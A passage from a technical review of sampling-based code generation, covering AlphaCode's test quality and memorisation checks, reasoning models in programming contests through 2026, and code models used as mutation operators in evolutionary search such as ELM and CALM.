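This rise is slow even though the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, is close to 0 when k is much smaller than 1/p and close to 1 when k is much larger. The share of problems solved with k samples is therefore roughly the share with p greater than 1/k, and a tenfold increase in k adds the problems with p between 1/(10k) and 1/k. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of solved problems, about as many problems must have p between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000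 as between 1/100,000 and 1/10,000, and so on.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a precise version of this for large k. Under mild conditions, the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). When nearly all problems are solved, the negative logarithm is almost equal to the unsolved share, so with b = 0.3, ten times as many samples would halve that share. On a single problem with p = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 samples reduces the chance of failure from 37% to 0.004%. The average improves more slowly because the remaining failures come from problems with tiny p.

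A better model raises p on many problems at once. In the straight-line approximation, the solve rate is a + b·log₁₀ k, where b is now the gain per tenfold increase in k. Li and colleagues found that larger models had a larger b. Gaining 5 more points takes about 120 times as many samples if b is 2.4 points, as in the last step of the best system, but only ten times as many if b is 5 points.

Pre-training helped more than a hundredfold increase in samples, since the model without it solved fewer problems with 100,000 samples than the model pre-trained on all GitHub code solved with 1,000. Extra samples mostly made up for differences in the type of pre-training data. The model pre-trained mostly on ordinary text was 2.7 points behind the GitHub model at 1,000 samples but only 0.3 points behind at 100,000.

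The benefit of a larger model is more mixed. The 41-billion-parameter model solved about as many problems with 10,000 samples as the 1.1-billion-parameter model did with a million. It has 37 times as many parameters, so if the compute per sample grows in proportion to size, it reached that level with less than half the compute. Compared with the 9-billion-parameter model, it needed about a third as many samples at the top of the range but has almost five times as many parameters, so it probably saved no compute. The 41-billion-parameter model's shortened training may be one reason. Brown and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama-3 using equal compute and found that the larger was almost always better on CodeContests, while the smaller did better on two sets of mathematical word problems and one of formal proofs.

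AlphaCode 2, which used Google's Gemini Pro model, needed about 100 samples per problem to match the original system's million, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). With a million samples and ten submissions per problem, it solved 43% of 77 problems from recent contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. A stronger search operator was not the only reason for the improvement, since AlphaCode 2 also had more and better training data and a second Gemini model that estimated the probability that each program was correct.

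### Correct programs that stayed in the pile

A correct program helps only if the system submits it. When AlphaCode picked its ten submissions at random from all its samples, Li and colleagues found, as expected, that drawing more samples did not raise the solve rate. Filtering and clustering made the rate rise with the number of samples, k, but it stayed well below pass@k.

The AlphaCode group ran the contest evaluation three times and, in the second and third runs, let the model continue after ten submissions. It solved 42 problems in these two runs combined, 7 of them only after the tenth submission. One of those 7 was among the easiest problems, with a rating of 900, and AlphaCode made 359 wrong submissions before a correct one. Removing the limit improved its average position from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, but it made 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4.

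Choosing the most common behaviour is a form of majority vote, so it misses the rare correct solutions that more samples bring in on harder problems. Brown and colleagues measured this on mathematical word problems, where no tests are available. As they increased the samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share on which their best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

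AlphaCode 2 addressed this by using its scoring model to pick the most promising program in each of the ten largest clusters, but it still could not submit a program from a smaller cluster.

### Weak tests and slow programs

AlphaCode's solve rates on CodeContests depend on the dataset's tests, which are weaker than the contests' own. Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters, so the group could not collect them. To measure the effect, they chose 50 problems in each dataset that their 1.1-billion-parameter model had solved and read one accepted program for each. HumanEval has no time limits for most problems, so its last cell in the table is empty.

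| Tests | Tests per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 30% for HumanEval means that a program that passes the tests can easily be wrong. It does not mean that Codex failed on 30% of the problems it was counted as solving, because the group read one accepted program per problem, and other samples for the same problem may have been correct.

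Heavy sampling makes weak tests more harmful. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p and is a false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes the tests, with probability q. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then q/(p + q). This is 1% on an easy problem with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, but 99% on a hard problem with p = 0.000001 and q = 0.0001. Ten samples on the hard problem would almost never produce an accepted program, so its weak tests would rarely do harm. A million samples would produce about 100 accepted programs, of which perhaps one is correct. In an evolutionary search, a false positive can also become a parent, and its descendants can pass because of the same gap in the tests.

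Li and colleagues added tests by mutating the inputs of existing ones. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered integers at random, and swapped or changed characters in text. They then ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. They also removed problems from the validation and test sets if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if their tests all had the same output, because a program that always prints one answer, such as "YES", could pass the latter.

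The remaining 4% is 2 programs out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The larger problem was that another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow for the contest. The tests missed them because slow programs fail mainly on long inputs, and none of the mutations makes an input much longer. Slow programs distorted the results most on hard problems. The largest model solved 7.8% of validation problems rated 2400 to 2700 but 31.6% of those rated 3200 to 3500, the hardest range. It solved none of the hardest problems in the test set. Li and colleagues attribute the 31.6% rate to slow programs and to the small number of problems that hard, eight in the validation set.

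The mutated tests also rejected correct programs. For *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program for each problem that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests had valid inputs. They also ran 1.72 million human submissions on the CodeContests tests. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, both because some inputs were invalid and because the dataset accepts only one output even where a problem allows several. Most of these problems are in the training set, but the test set has the same fault. Brown and colleagues ran the dataset's correct Python solutions to 122 test problems, and for 35 of the problems at least one solution failed. Solve rates on CodeContests are therefore raised by wrong and slow programs that pass the tests and lowered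 by correct programs that fail them, and the two errors may not cancel out. The Codeforces results have neither error because the site's own judge ran the programs.

A smaller set of tests can be more accurate than a larger one. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a program for each problem that generates inputs, including tricky ones. With about 25 tests per problem, against about 100 in CodeContests, the new tests gave accurate verdicts on over 80% more problems. *CodeContests-O* (2026) uses about 40 tests per problem, refined by running them on known correct and incorrect solutions.

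Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, went further and had a model read each wrong program and construct an input that makes the program fail. With invalid inputs removed, the CodeContests tests rejected only 76% to 78% of wrong human submissions. Adding the targeted inputs to the tests from Wang and colleagues raised this to 96%. These rates are the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, so they can't be compared with the 4% above, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The stricter tests lowered the scores of newer models by 1.7 to 3.5 points, for example from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2. Shi and colleagues measured these scores with one sample per problem, which gives a weak test few chances to accept a wrong program.

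Even contest organisers' tests accept some wrong programs. According to *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a collection from one online judge contains 1,046 submissions that passed the standard tests before another user found an input that made them fail.

### Did AlphaCode copy?

A model trained on millions of human programs might solve new problems by copying old solutions. Splitting the data by date rules out copying a whole solution to the same problem, but not the key part of a solution to a similar one. Li and colleagues therefore took 100 correct AlphaCode programs for 16 validation problems and found the longest stretch of text that each shared with the full training data. They did the same for human solutions. The shared stretches were similar in length, though slightly longer on average for AlphaCode. They exceeded 600 characters in about 3% of human solutions and less than 1% of AlphaCode's.

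Most of the shared text was routine code for reading the input. The group also broke 50 of AlphaCode's programs down into the pieces they shared with the training data and found no solution whose central idea had been copied. This method can't detect a borrowed idea that the model rewrote with new variable names.

AlphaCode's sensitivity to the wording of a problem is separate evidence that it was not reciting memorized solutions. For five problems, the group replaced the story with a plain statement of what to compute, and the share of correct samples at least tripled each time. In one, it rose from 12% to 56% when the description became a single sentence asking for the bitwise AND of a list of numbers. When the group reworded another problem to ask for the opposite, the share of samples that solved the original fell from 17.1% to 0.1%. The model evidently worked from the description, and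 much of its difficulty was in working out the task from the story.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam et al., 2022) independently compared 44 correct AlphaCode programs for 22 problems, taken from DeepMind's website, with 31,736 human submissions to the same problems. The similarity of two programs was the number of overlapping three-token sequences they shared, divided by the number that occurred in either. The similarity between each AlphaCode program and its closest human match averaged 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Only 3.3% of the sequences in AlphaCode's C++ programs, and 8.9% in its Python programs, appeared in none of the human solutions.

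Four AlphaCode programs were identical to human ones, all on problems with the lowest rating, 800. The 22 problems appear to date from after the end of AlphaCode's training data, so the model is unlikely to have seen those submissions. There are few sensible ways to write a short program for an easy problem, and two people may also write the same one. One would also expect a model trained to write like human programmers to share short sequences with their code, so this overlap doesn't show that it copied their methods.

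All of the programs in the comparison had counted as correct on the tests. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues also ran them on inputs of the largest size that each problem allowed, and 8 of AlphaCode's 22 C++ programs and 5 of its 22 Python programs did not finish within five seconds. The slow ones often had needlessly nested loops.

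## Reasoning models in programming contests from 2025

AlphaCode's model wrote each program in one pass, without access to the results of running it. Separate software designed by DeepMind's researchers did all the checking afterwards. A reasoning model does part of that work before it answers, by generating a long chain of thought in which it can plan, try an approach and abandon it. Developers train this ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of attempt that succeed become more likely. If the model can also run code, one sample may contain several programs, their test results and the corrections that followed.

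### Hand-built selection and longer reasoning

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two reasoning models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, some with smaller inputs or simpler conditions, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points. Contestants can make up to 50 submissions per problem and keep their best result on each subtask.

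The first model, o1-ioi, used a sampling and selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. For each subtask, OpenAI drew 10,000 programs and grouped those that gave the same outputs on 256 generated inputs. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and test results, using weights tuned on earlier olympiads. The system competed live under the contestants' rules and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions allowed per problem at random would have earned 156 points on average. Submitting all the programs, had the rules allowed it, would have earned 362, about 150 more than the system scored and just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

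The second model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no hand-built procedure for the olympiad. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, drew 1,024 samples and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64 points. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but o3's training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI also searched that data for the problems.

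Part of the checking had moved into o3's chain of thought. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the outputs of the two. In one case it ran both on random strings of up to four letters. o3 learned this strategy during training without being explicitly programmed to use it.

OpenAI also simulated 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, with ten submissions per problem. Codeforces ratings work like those in chess, so o3's 510-point lead over the full o1-ioi system means it would rank higher in about 95% of contests.

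| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without a chain of thought | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

OpenAI concludes that what o3 learned in training made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. OpenAI reports no run that combines the two, so the comparison doesn't show how much the procedure would have added to o3. o3 also still relied on outside sampling. According to the paper's appendix, the Codeforces system drew 1,162 samples per problem and used a learned scoring function to pick ten. The appendix gives the number of correct samples for each of the 102 problems, so readers can work out how much sampling and selection each contributed.

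| Programs submitted | Problems solved, of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 46 on average |
| Ten random samples | 62 on average |
| Ten samples picked by the scoring function | 73 |
| All 1,162 samples | 79 |

A single answer from o3 solved 45% of these problems, and sampling and selection together raised that to 72%. The scoring function was good at finding rare correct programs. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct, and it ranked one of them first. On six problems, some samples were correct but the scoring function selected none of them for submission. On the other 23 unsolved problems, no sample was correct.

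*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark built from past IOI and ICPC problems, shows a similar gap between one answer and many. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach medal-level scores on it, but their pass@1 stayed relatively low. A medal in such a test reflects the best of many samples, and an operator's chance of success per call may be much lower.

### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

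At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 with 21 submissions (ICPC, 2025). An OpenAI system solved all 12. It worked from the same problem sheets and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). OpenAI staff quoted by Willison (2025) reported that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and its ninth was correct on the hardest one, for a total of 20 submissions. The system could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, a result that would have placed second.

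The next ICPC finals are not until April 2027, so the newest results come from other contests. In July 2026, an OpenAI system entered the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for 12 of the world's best competitors run by the Japanese site AtCoder. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Two of the problems were solved only by the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness (the software around a model) that increased the computation spent on each problem. The system solved three problems quickly, the fourth after about three hours and several failed attempts, and the last one later still.

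*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes such a system in more detail. The group, at Nvidia, ran a 550-billion-parameter model on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, while the best contestant scored 498.27 and the gold-medal threshold was 361.12. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. The system used up to 760 GPUs, far more computing power than the contestants had.

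The group's procedure, GenCorrect, resembles a short evolutionary search, with earlier programs as parents and subtask scores as their fitness. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 candidate programs for a problem. The software submits ten that differ from one another, and the judge returns a score for each subtask. The next prompt contains the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works, address the remaining gaps and keep some variety.

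Before the contest, Ficek and colleagues measured the procedure on the IOI 2025 problems. The large model's average rose from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. This gain of 158 points can't be credited to feedback alone, because later rounds also added new candidates and new submissions. The same model scored 505 when the group drew 200 independent samples and counted the best result on each subtask, with no limit on submissions. The first round's 200 candidates therefore probably contained programs worth far more than 343.9 points that were not among the ten submissions.

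The form of the feedback seems to matter. ICPC judges report only whether a program is correct, without partial scores. On the ICPC 2025 problems, the number the large model solved rose only from 9.0 to 9.6 and stopped rising after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail verdicts carry too little information to guide revision. A search operator faces the same difficulty if its evaluator only accepts or rejects programs.

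For the live contest, the group stored the model's weights at lower precision, which made it generate text 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-sample result on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points. They used the extra speed to generate 1,000 candidates in the last round instead of 200. Five later runs of the standard procedure on IOI 2026 averaged 521.72, and the lowest, 495.0, was slightly below the best human score. The live score was therefore not a fluke, though the system would not always repeat it.

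By a rough calculation, the group's system generated a similar amount of text per problem to AlphaCode, but in fewer than two thousand long attempts instead of a million short ones. Its model wrote about 84,000 tokens per answer on the IOI 2025 problems. At that length, the 1,800 candidates for each problem in the live run come to about 150 million tokens. AlphaCode's million programs would come to about 200 million tokens if they were as long as the median human solution, 606 characters, and a token covered three characters.

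Small models can close some of the gap with larger models by making more attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The model scored 439.28 points on IOI 2025 with at most 2,000 generations, just above the gold threshold of 438.3, and 507.66 with at most 5,000. It solved 10 problems on ICPC 2025, but two of them took more than 100 submissions, while OpenAI's system submitted 20 programs in the whole contest.

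### Leaked problems

A live contest protects against leakage because nobody outside the jury has seen the problems. Scores on past contests are less reliable because solutions appear online within days and may enter the training data of later models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of recent olympiad-level problems designed to avoid leakage. The paper reported in June 2025 that models failed on all of the benchmark's hardest problems and were much better at implementing a known method than at finding a new one.

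That result is out of date. Ficek and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, taking one sample per problem. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best, solving 83.8% of the whole benchmark, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 78.2%. Nvidia's own contest model solved 74.5%, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, released only months earlier, solved 45.6%.

The benchmark becomes less protected against leaks as it ages, since the training data of any model trained in 2026 could include problems published in 2025. Ficek and colleagues removed the benchmark's problems and close copies of them from the data they used to specialise their own models. They did not remove them from those models' earlier general training, and they had no control over how other companies trained theirs. Some of the rise since June 2025 may therefore come from leaks, but the wins on new problems in 2026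 make it unlikely that leaks explain most of it.

Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it. Ficek and colleagues chose the training data and settings of their contest system by comparing scores on IOI 2025. A high score on that contest is partly a result of those choices, so the IOI 2026 run deserves more weight.

### Contests without a right answer

AtCoder's heuristic contests pose optimisation problems for which nobody can compute the best answer in a reasonable time. One example is planning the shortest route for a van with a thousand deliveries. Any route that reaches every address is valid, and shorter routes score higher. A contestant usually starts with a simple program that works and improves it for hours, much as an evolutionary search does.

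AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) describes a contest with the main parts of an evolutionary program search. Contestants work on one problem and see provisional scores during the contest. They can resubmit without a penalty but must wait five minutes between submissions. Afterwards the organisers rank contestants by running each one's last valid submission on new inputs. A program that fits the provisional inputs too closely will therefore lose points at the end, whereas a search that reports the score it optimised has no such check. The wait allows at most 12 official scores an hour, far fewer than evolutionary searches usually get, although contestants can also test programs on their own machines.

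Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built the benchmark *ALE-Bench* (2025) from these contests. The contests it lists lasted between 4 and 367 hours (about 15 days). Sakana AI reports in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* that its own agent came 21st among 1,000 people in a live contest in May 2025. The agent later won a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. According to Sakana AI, the agent used several frontier models and found a better algorithm than the one the problem setters had in mind.

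OpenAI's results in the heuristic division of the World Tour Finals improved just as quickly. In 2025 its model led for much of the ten hours but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer whose score was about 9.5% higher (Government Technology, *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*, 2025). In 2026 OpenAI's system won easily over two days, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that human competitors would need at least a few more days to match its score (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

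Of the contest results, these wins come closest to testing what an evolutionary search needs, because the system had to keep improving a working program against a numerical score. They are weaker evidence about the model as a search operator, because the final score depends on both the model's proposals and the harness that selected which to keep.

### What contests measure about an operator

Invalid code is no longer a serious problem on small, self-contained programs. In OpenAI's test, at least 98% of o3's samples were correct on each of the eight Codeforces problems with the lowest rating, 800, so at least 98% must also have compiled and run. By contrast, more than a third of AlphaCode's C++ samples had syntax errors. On the hardest contest problems, current models can also find algorithms that few or no people find within the time limit.

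Contests measure the variety of a model's programs poorly, because one correct program is enough to solve a problem. More than half of o3's samples were correct on 46 of the 102 Codeforces problems, but the hundreds of correct programs for a problem may all have used the same method. On the 23 problems that o3 never solved, OpenAI's counts don't show whether its 1,162 samples per problem repeated one mistake or tried different ideas. This difference is crucial for an evolutionary search, because selection needs failures that differ from one another. GenCorrect evidently does not rely on the model for variety, since it uses a rule to pick dissimilar programs for each round of submissions.

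A contest also supplies unusually good information. The problem statement defines the task exactly, the examples show correct outputs, and experts have written the hidden tests. When o3 compared a fast program with a slow one, it relied on being able to write a slow program that is certainly correct for small inputs. There may be no such reference for a program that steers a robot or summarises a document. The model then has to judge its own work, and Ficek and colleagues cite earlier research that found self-correction unreliable without outside feedback.

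## Evolution through Large Models: a code model as the mutation operator

In 2022, Lehman and colleagues introduced Evolution through Large Models (ELM), in which a code model revised earlier programs for 2,000 rounds. By comparison, Nvidia's GenCorrect puts earlier programs back into the prompt for four rounds. In ELM, the model is only the mutation operator. It receives one existing program and proposes a change, and its prompt contains neither the program's score nor the goal of the search. An evaluator scores the result, and the MAP-Elites algorithm determines whether to store it.

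### Learning from changes to code

Programmers usually keep code in a version-control system, which stores each change as a diff, which lists the lines removed, the lines added and their position in the file. The programmer attaches a commit message, a short note explaining the change. In 2020, Alex Ray and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI trained language models on these diffs and messages from GitHub. Such diff models read a file and a commit message and predict the diff. ELM's mutation operator was a diff model with 300 million parameters.

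The training loss covered only the diff, so that the model would learn to predict changes rather than memorise files and messages. *Diff Models* (2023), a release of open models by the research group CarperAI, gives an idea of how much this matters. The group trained CodeGen, Salesforce's family of code models, on changes from GitHub and tested the results on 1,000 faulty Python functions. The model with 6 billion parameters repaired 4.8% of them when the loss covered only the diff, and 2.3% when it covered the whole text. These rates are low partly because a repair had to match the original correct function character for character.

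CodeGen repaired 4.5% without any training on diffs, so on this test the operator's ability came almost entirely from ordinary training on code. Lehman and colleagues had seen signs of this when general OpenAI models, with either a suitable prompt or a text-editing interface, repaired small programs better than their own diff model did. Meyerson and colleagues later evolved the same kind of programs as ELM without a diff model.

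To mutate a program, ELM randomly picks one of three commit messages and has the model write the matching diff: "Changed make_walker function" (40% probability), "Changed parameters in make_walker function" (30%) or "Small change to make_walker function" (30%). In every program of the main experiment, make_walker builds a walking robot. In the notation q(y | X, c), X is the parent program and c is the message. A user can therefore change the distribution of children by rewriting the message, whereas genetic programming would require coding a new kind of edit.

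### Five bugs in one step

Lehman and colleagues compared the diff model with random edits on 4-Parity, a four-bit program in which they planted five bugs. The program names its inputs b1 to b4, and a comment explains that the result is 0 for even parity and 1 for odd. They added the bugs cumulatively, first changing b1 to c1 in the sum, then b2 to c2 and so on, and finally changing the divisor. Each operator had a single step to repair the program, and no random mutation fixed all five bugs at once.

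The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs because its edits are independent. If a mutation corrects any given bug with probability 1/20, it repairs all five once in 3.2 million trials on average. The chance of at least one complete repair in the experiment's 100,000 trials would then be about 3%.

A search also could not fix these bugs one at a time, because partial repairs do not raise a program's score enough for it to be selected. The name c1 is undefined in Python, so the program crashes as long as one wrong name is left. With all four names correct and only the divisor wrong, it gives the right answer for 5 of the 16 possible inputs. A program that always returns 0 is right for 8 of them. A selection rule that counts correct answers would therefore rank that program above one that is a single character away from the solution.

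The diff model repaired all five bugs in one step. Its success rate hardly changed as the number of bugs rose from one to four, then dropped with the fifth, so the rate depended more on the number of different kinds of bug than on the total number of bugs.

This happens because the diff model writes the corrected line one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The chance of a complete repair is the chance of making the first correction, times the chance of making the second given the first, and so on. With random edits, every factor is 1/20. But once the diff model has written b1 to match the function's inputs, b2 is by far the most likely continuation. If the first correction had a probability of 0.3 and the next three 0.95 each, the model would fix all four names in 26% of trials, against one in 160,000 for random edits. Correct names don't help the model predict that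 the 3 should be a 2, though, so the fifth bug multiplies the chance of a complete repair by another small factor.

Lehman and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second function, which computes ax² + bx + c. They changed one or both plus signs to minus signs. Random mutation did much worse with two wrong signs than with one, while the diff model did equally well whether one or two signs were wrong.

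The comparison was fair to random mutation in some respects. Evolution through Large Models let it only replace one element of the program with another, which is all these repairs require, and tuned the mutation rate by hand. But the diff model could use the comment that explains the function, which random mutation can't, and it also received the commit message "Fixed bugs". It had probably seen many correct parity functions in training too, because parity is a common exercise. The experiment shows that a code model can make several matching changes at once to familiar code, but it is weaker evidence about programs unlike those in the training data.

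### A million mutations per run

The main experiment uses Sodarace, a simulated two-dimensional world of robots made of point masses and springs, because the group expected the model to have no experience with it. All the springs lengthen and shorten with the same period, but each has its own strength and starting point in the cycle. A robot's fitness is the distance it travels over flat ground in a fixed time. The candidates are Python programs that build a robot by calling one function to add a mass and another to add a spring, so a loop can produce dozens of parts in a few lines.

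Each run began from one of four simple hand-written programs. The Square program connects four corner masses to each other and to a fifth in the middle, and the Radial program places masses in a circle. The other two lay out masses on a grid and use formulas to determine which ones to connect and how each spring moves. In one, the model could change only the formulas, and in the other it could also rewrite the code that applied them.

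MAP-Elites sorted the robots by height, width and mass, with each trait divided into 12 ranges, which gives 1,728 cells. Each run had 2,000 rounds of 512 diffs, or 1,024,000 candidates. The group made three runs from each starting program.

Nearly all the starting programs led to an almost full grid. Square was the slowest, since a heavy robot made of squares needs a loop or repeated function calls to join many of them, and in some runs these appeared late. In the program for one fast robot descended from Square, the model had renamed the function that makes squares to make_sensor, altered it and called it five times, although the robot has no sensors. Another evolved program contained the comment "acrylic of current (m)". Such oddities do no harm when the evaluator scores only the robot.

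After the first runs, Lehman and colleagues fine-tuned the diff model on the accepted diffs, meaning those whose robots had entered the grid. In new runs, the fine-tuned model filled more cells and reached a higher total fitness over all cells. Its validity rate was also significantly higher, which may account for much of the other two gains, since the search gets more working candidates from the same million attempts even if each one is no better than before. A second round of fine-tuning brought diminishing returns in preliminary tests. Lehman and colleagues had weighted all accepted diffs equally, and they suggest that favouring the changes with more impact might help.

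The Sodarace runs show that a small code model can drive a long search in an unfamiliar domain, but they included no comparison with random edits or with robots written from scratch. The evidence that the model is a better operator than random mutation comes mainly from the two bug-fixing tests.

### Dependence on the setup, and robots that exploited the simulator

Unlike genetic programming, ELM didn't need people to list the permitted building blocks, but its results still depended on human design choices. In early experiments, programs wrote a robot's masses and springs directly into a data structure. The diff model made more useful changes once programs instead used a small set of functions that looked more like ordinary Python. Those functions also stopped programs from building robots that would break the physics engine, for instance by attaching too many springs to one mass.

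The starting program also mattered. Runs from Radial produced the robots with the highest fitness on average, but many of these moved chaotically, meaning that a slight change in starting conditions would lead to very different motion. Every robot started in the same position on the same flat ground, so a motion that depended on those exact conditions could score as well as a reliable one. The Radial robots adapted poorly to other terrain, and the group left them out of the later stages.

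The grid program with fully editable code also produced chaotic robots at first. They became more regular and faster when the group used a diff model fine-tuned on the products of the more restricted grid program. The training data had evidently changed the kind of robot the operator tended to produce. Lehman and colleagues also propose adding randomness to the simulation, which would correct the fault in the evaluator.

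### Training a robot designer on the evolved programs

The group then used the evolved programs to train a model that designs a robot for a given terrain. Reinforcement learning alone could not have produced this model, because a model that has not been trained on Sodarace writes almost no valid robots and so would receive almost no rewards to learn from.

From nine runs with the fine-tuned operator, "Evolution through Large Models" collected every program that had entered the grid and reached at least half of the best fitness found in its cell. This gave 280,000 programs, roughly 3% of the candidates at a million per run. A stricter threshold of 80% left 95,000. Keeping only the programs in the final grids, without those that had been replaced along the way, left 13,000, and models trained on these did worse and became unstable in the next stage.

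Models trained on the two larger sets wrote robots about as good and as varied as the data. In the last stage, the group used reinforcement learning, giving the model a terrain as an additional input and rewarding it for the distance its robots covered. The terrains were a wall on the left, a wall on the right, and either a low tunnel or bumpy ground. The model learned to build a different robot for each. These robots usually matched or beat the best of 1,024 samples from the data or from the model before this stage, though sometimes only narrowly, and some training runs failed. The comparison also favours reinforcement learning because it used about 100,000 samples in training.

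A further test gradually varied the height of the tunnel. The model produced the same robot for every height, and it could not get through all the tunnels. The group took this as a sign that the model had not learned how a robot's height affects its movement.

### Choosing what the operator learns from

Later groups have trained operators on much more data. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used records of searches on other problems. They ran searches on 371 optimisation tasks with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, and kept 156,731 steps. The child scored higher than its parent in 39.4% of these steps, the same in 19.2% and lower in 41.3%.

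They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the steps and had it search for a better bound (lower is better) in an open problem posed by Paul Erdős. The untrained model reached 0.404. Training on only the improving steps lowered this to 0.381, but training on all steps raised it to 0.492, so training on another model's failures can make a model a worse operator. Across 22 tasks outside the training data, the trained models beat their untrained versions by 10.22% on average.

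Training can also make step size controllable. ELM used messages such as "Small change to make_walker function" to request small steps, but Lehman and colleagues do not report whether the resulting changes were smaller. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) tested such requests in *ELMER*, using an 8-billion-parameter model that evolves trading strategies. They ran parent and child on the same hourly prices and measured step size as the share of hours in which their trading signals differed. When the model was given only the words low, medium and high, the correlation between requested and actual step size was 0.018.

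Training on examples labelled with measured step sizes raised the correlation to 0.310. A further stage, which taught the model to prefer whichever of two children of the same parent was closer to the requested size, raised it to 0.824. With this control, searches improved faster than with hand-designed random edits to the strategies' code. On price data held back from the search, however, the last training stage did not improve the average strategy, whose return relative to risk was 0.448 with that stage and 0.481 without it.

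### Training the operator while the search runs

ELM's operator stayed fixed during each run, whereas *CALM* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) updates its operator continually. The search evolves heuristics, short decision rules for problems such as packing items into bins or planning routes. A 7-billion-parameter model writes a group of programs from each prompt, and the evaluator's results determine a reward for each program. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above average and less likely to write ones like those that scored below.

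CALM's reward compares a program with the best parent in its prompt. If that parent's routes have a total length of 100, a child with routes totaling 95 gets a reward of 1.05, and one with routes totaling 105 gets about −0.02. A child that matches a parent's score gets −0.6, a penalty meant to discourage copying, and a program that crashes gets −0.85. A slightly worse but different program thus gets a much higher reward than a copy, which suits a search that needs variety.

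Training lowered the average distance from the best achievable result from 1.78% to 0.71% on bin packing. On the orienteering problem, in which a route of limited length has to collect as much prize money as possible, it fell from 19.89% to 17.41%. Each average comes from only three runs. The search rules mattered about as much as training. CALM clears most of its population when progress stalls, and with one setting that did this too soon, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, at 1.93% on bin packing and 27.22% on orienteering.

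Rewards of this kind become less informative as a search goes on. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACEvolve++* that late candidates are mostly small variations on a strong parent, so their scores are nearly equal. If four programs have rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and another four have 0.901, 0.903, 0.905 and 0.907, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups the same values, from −1.34 to 1.34. The model then learns as strongly from tiny differences, which may be noise, as from large ones.

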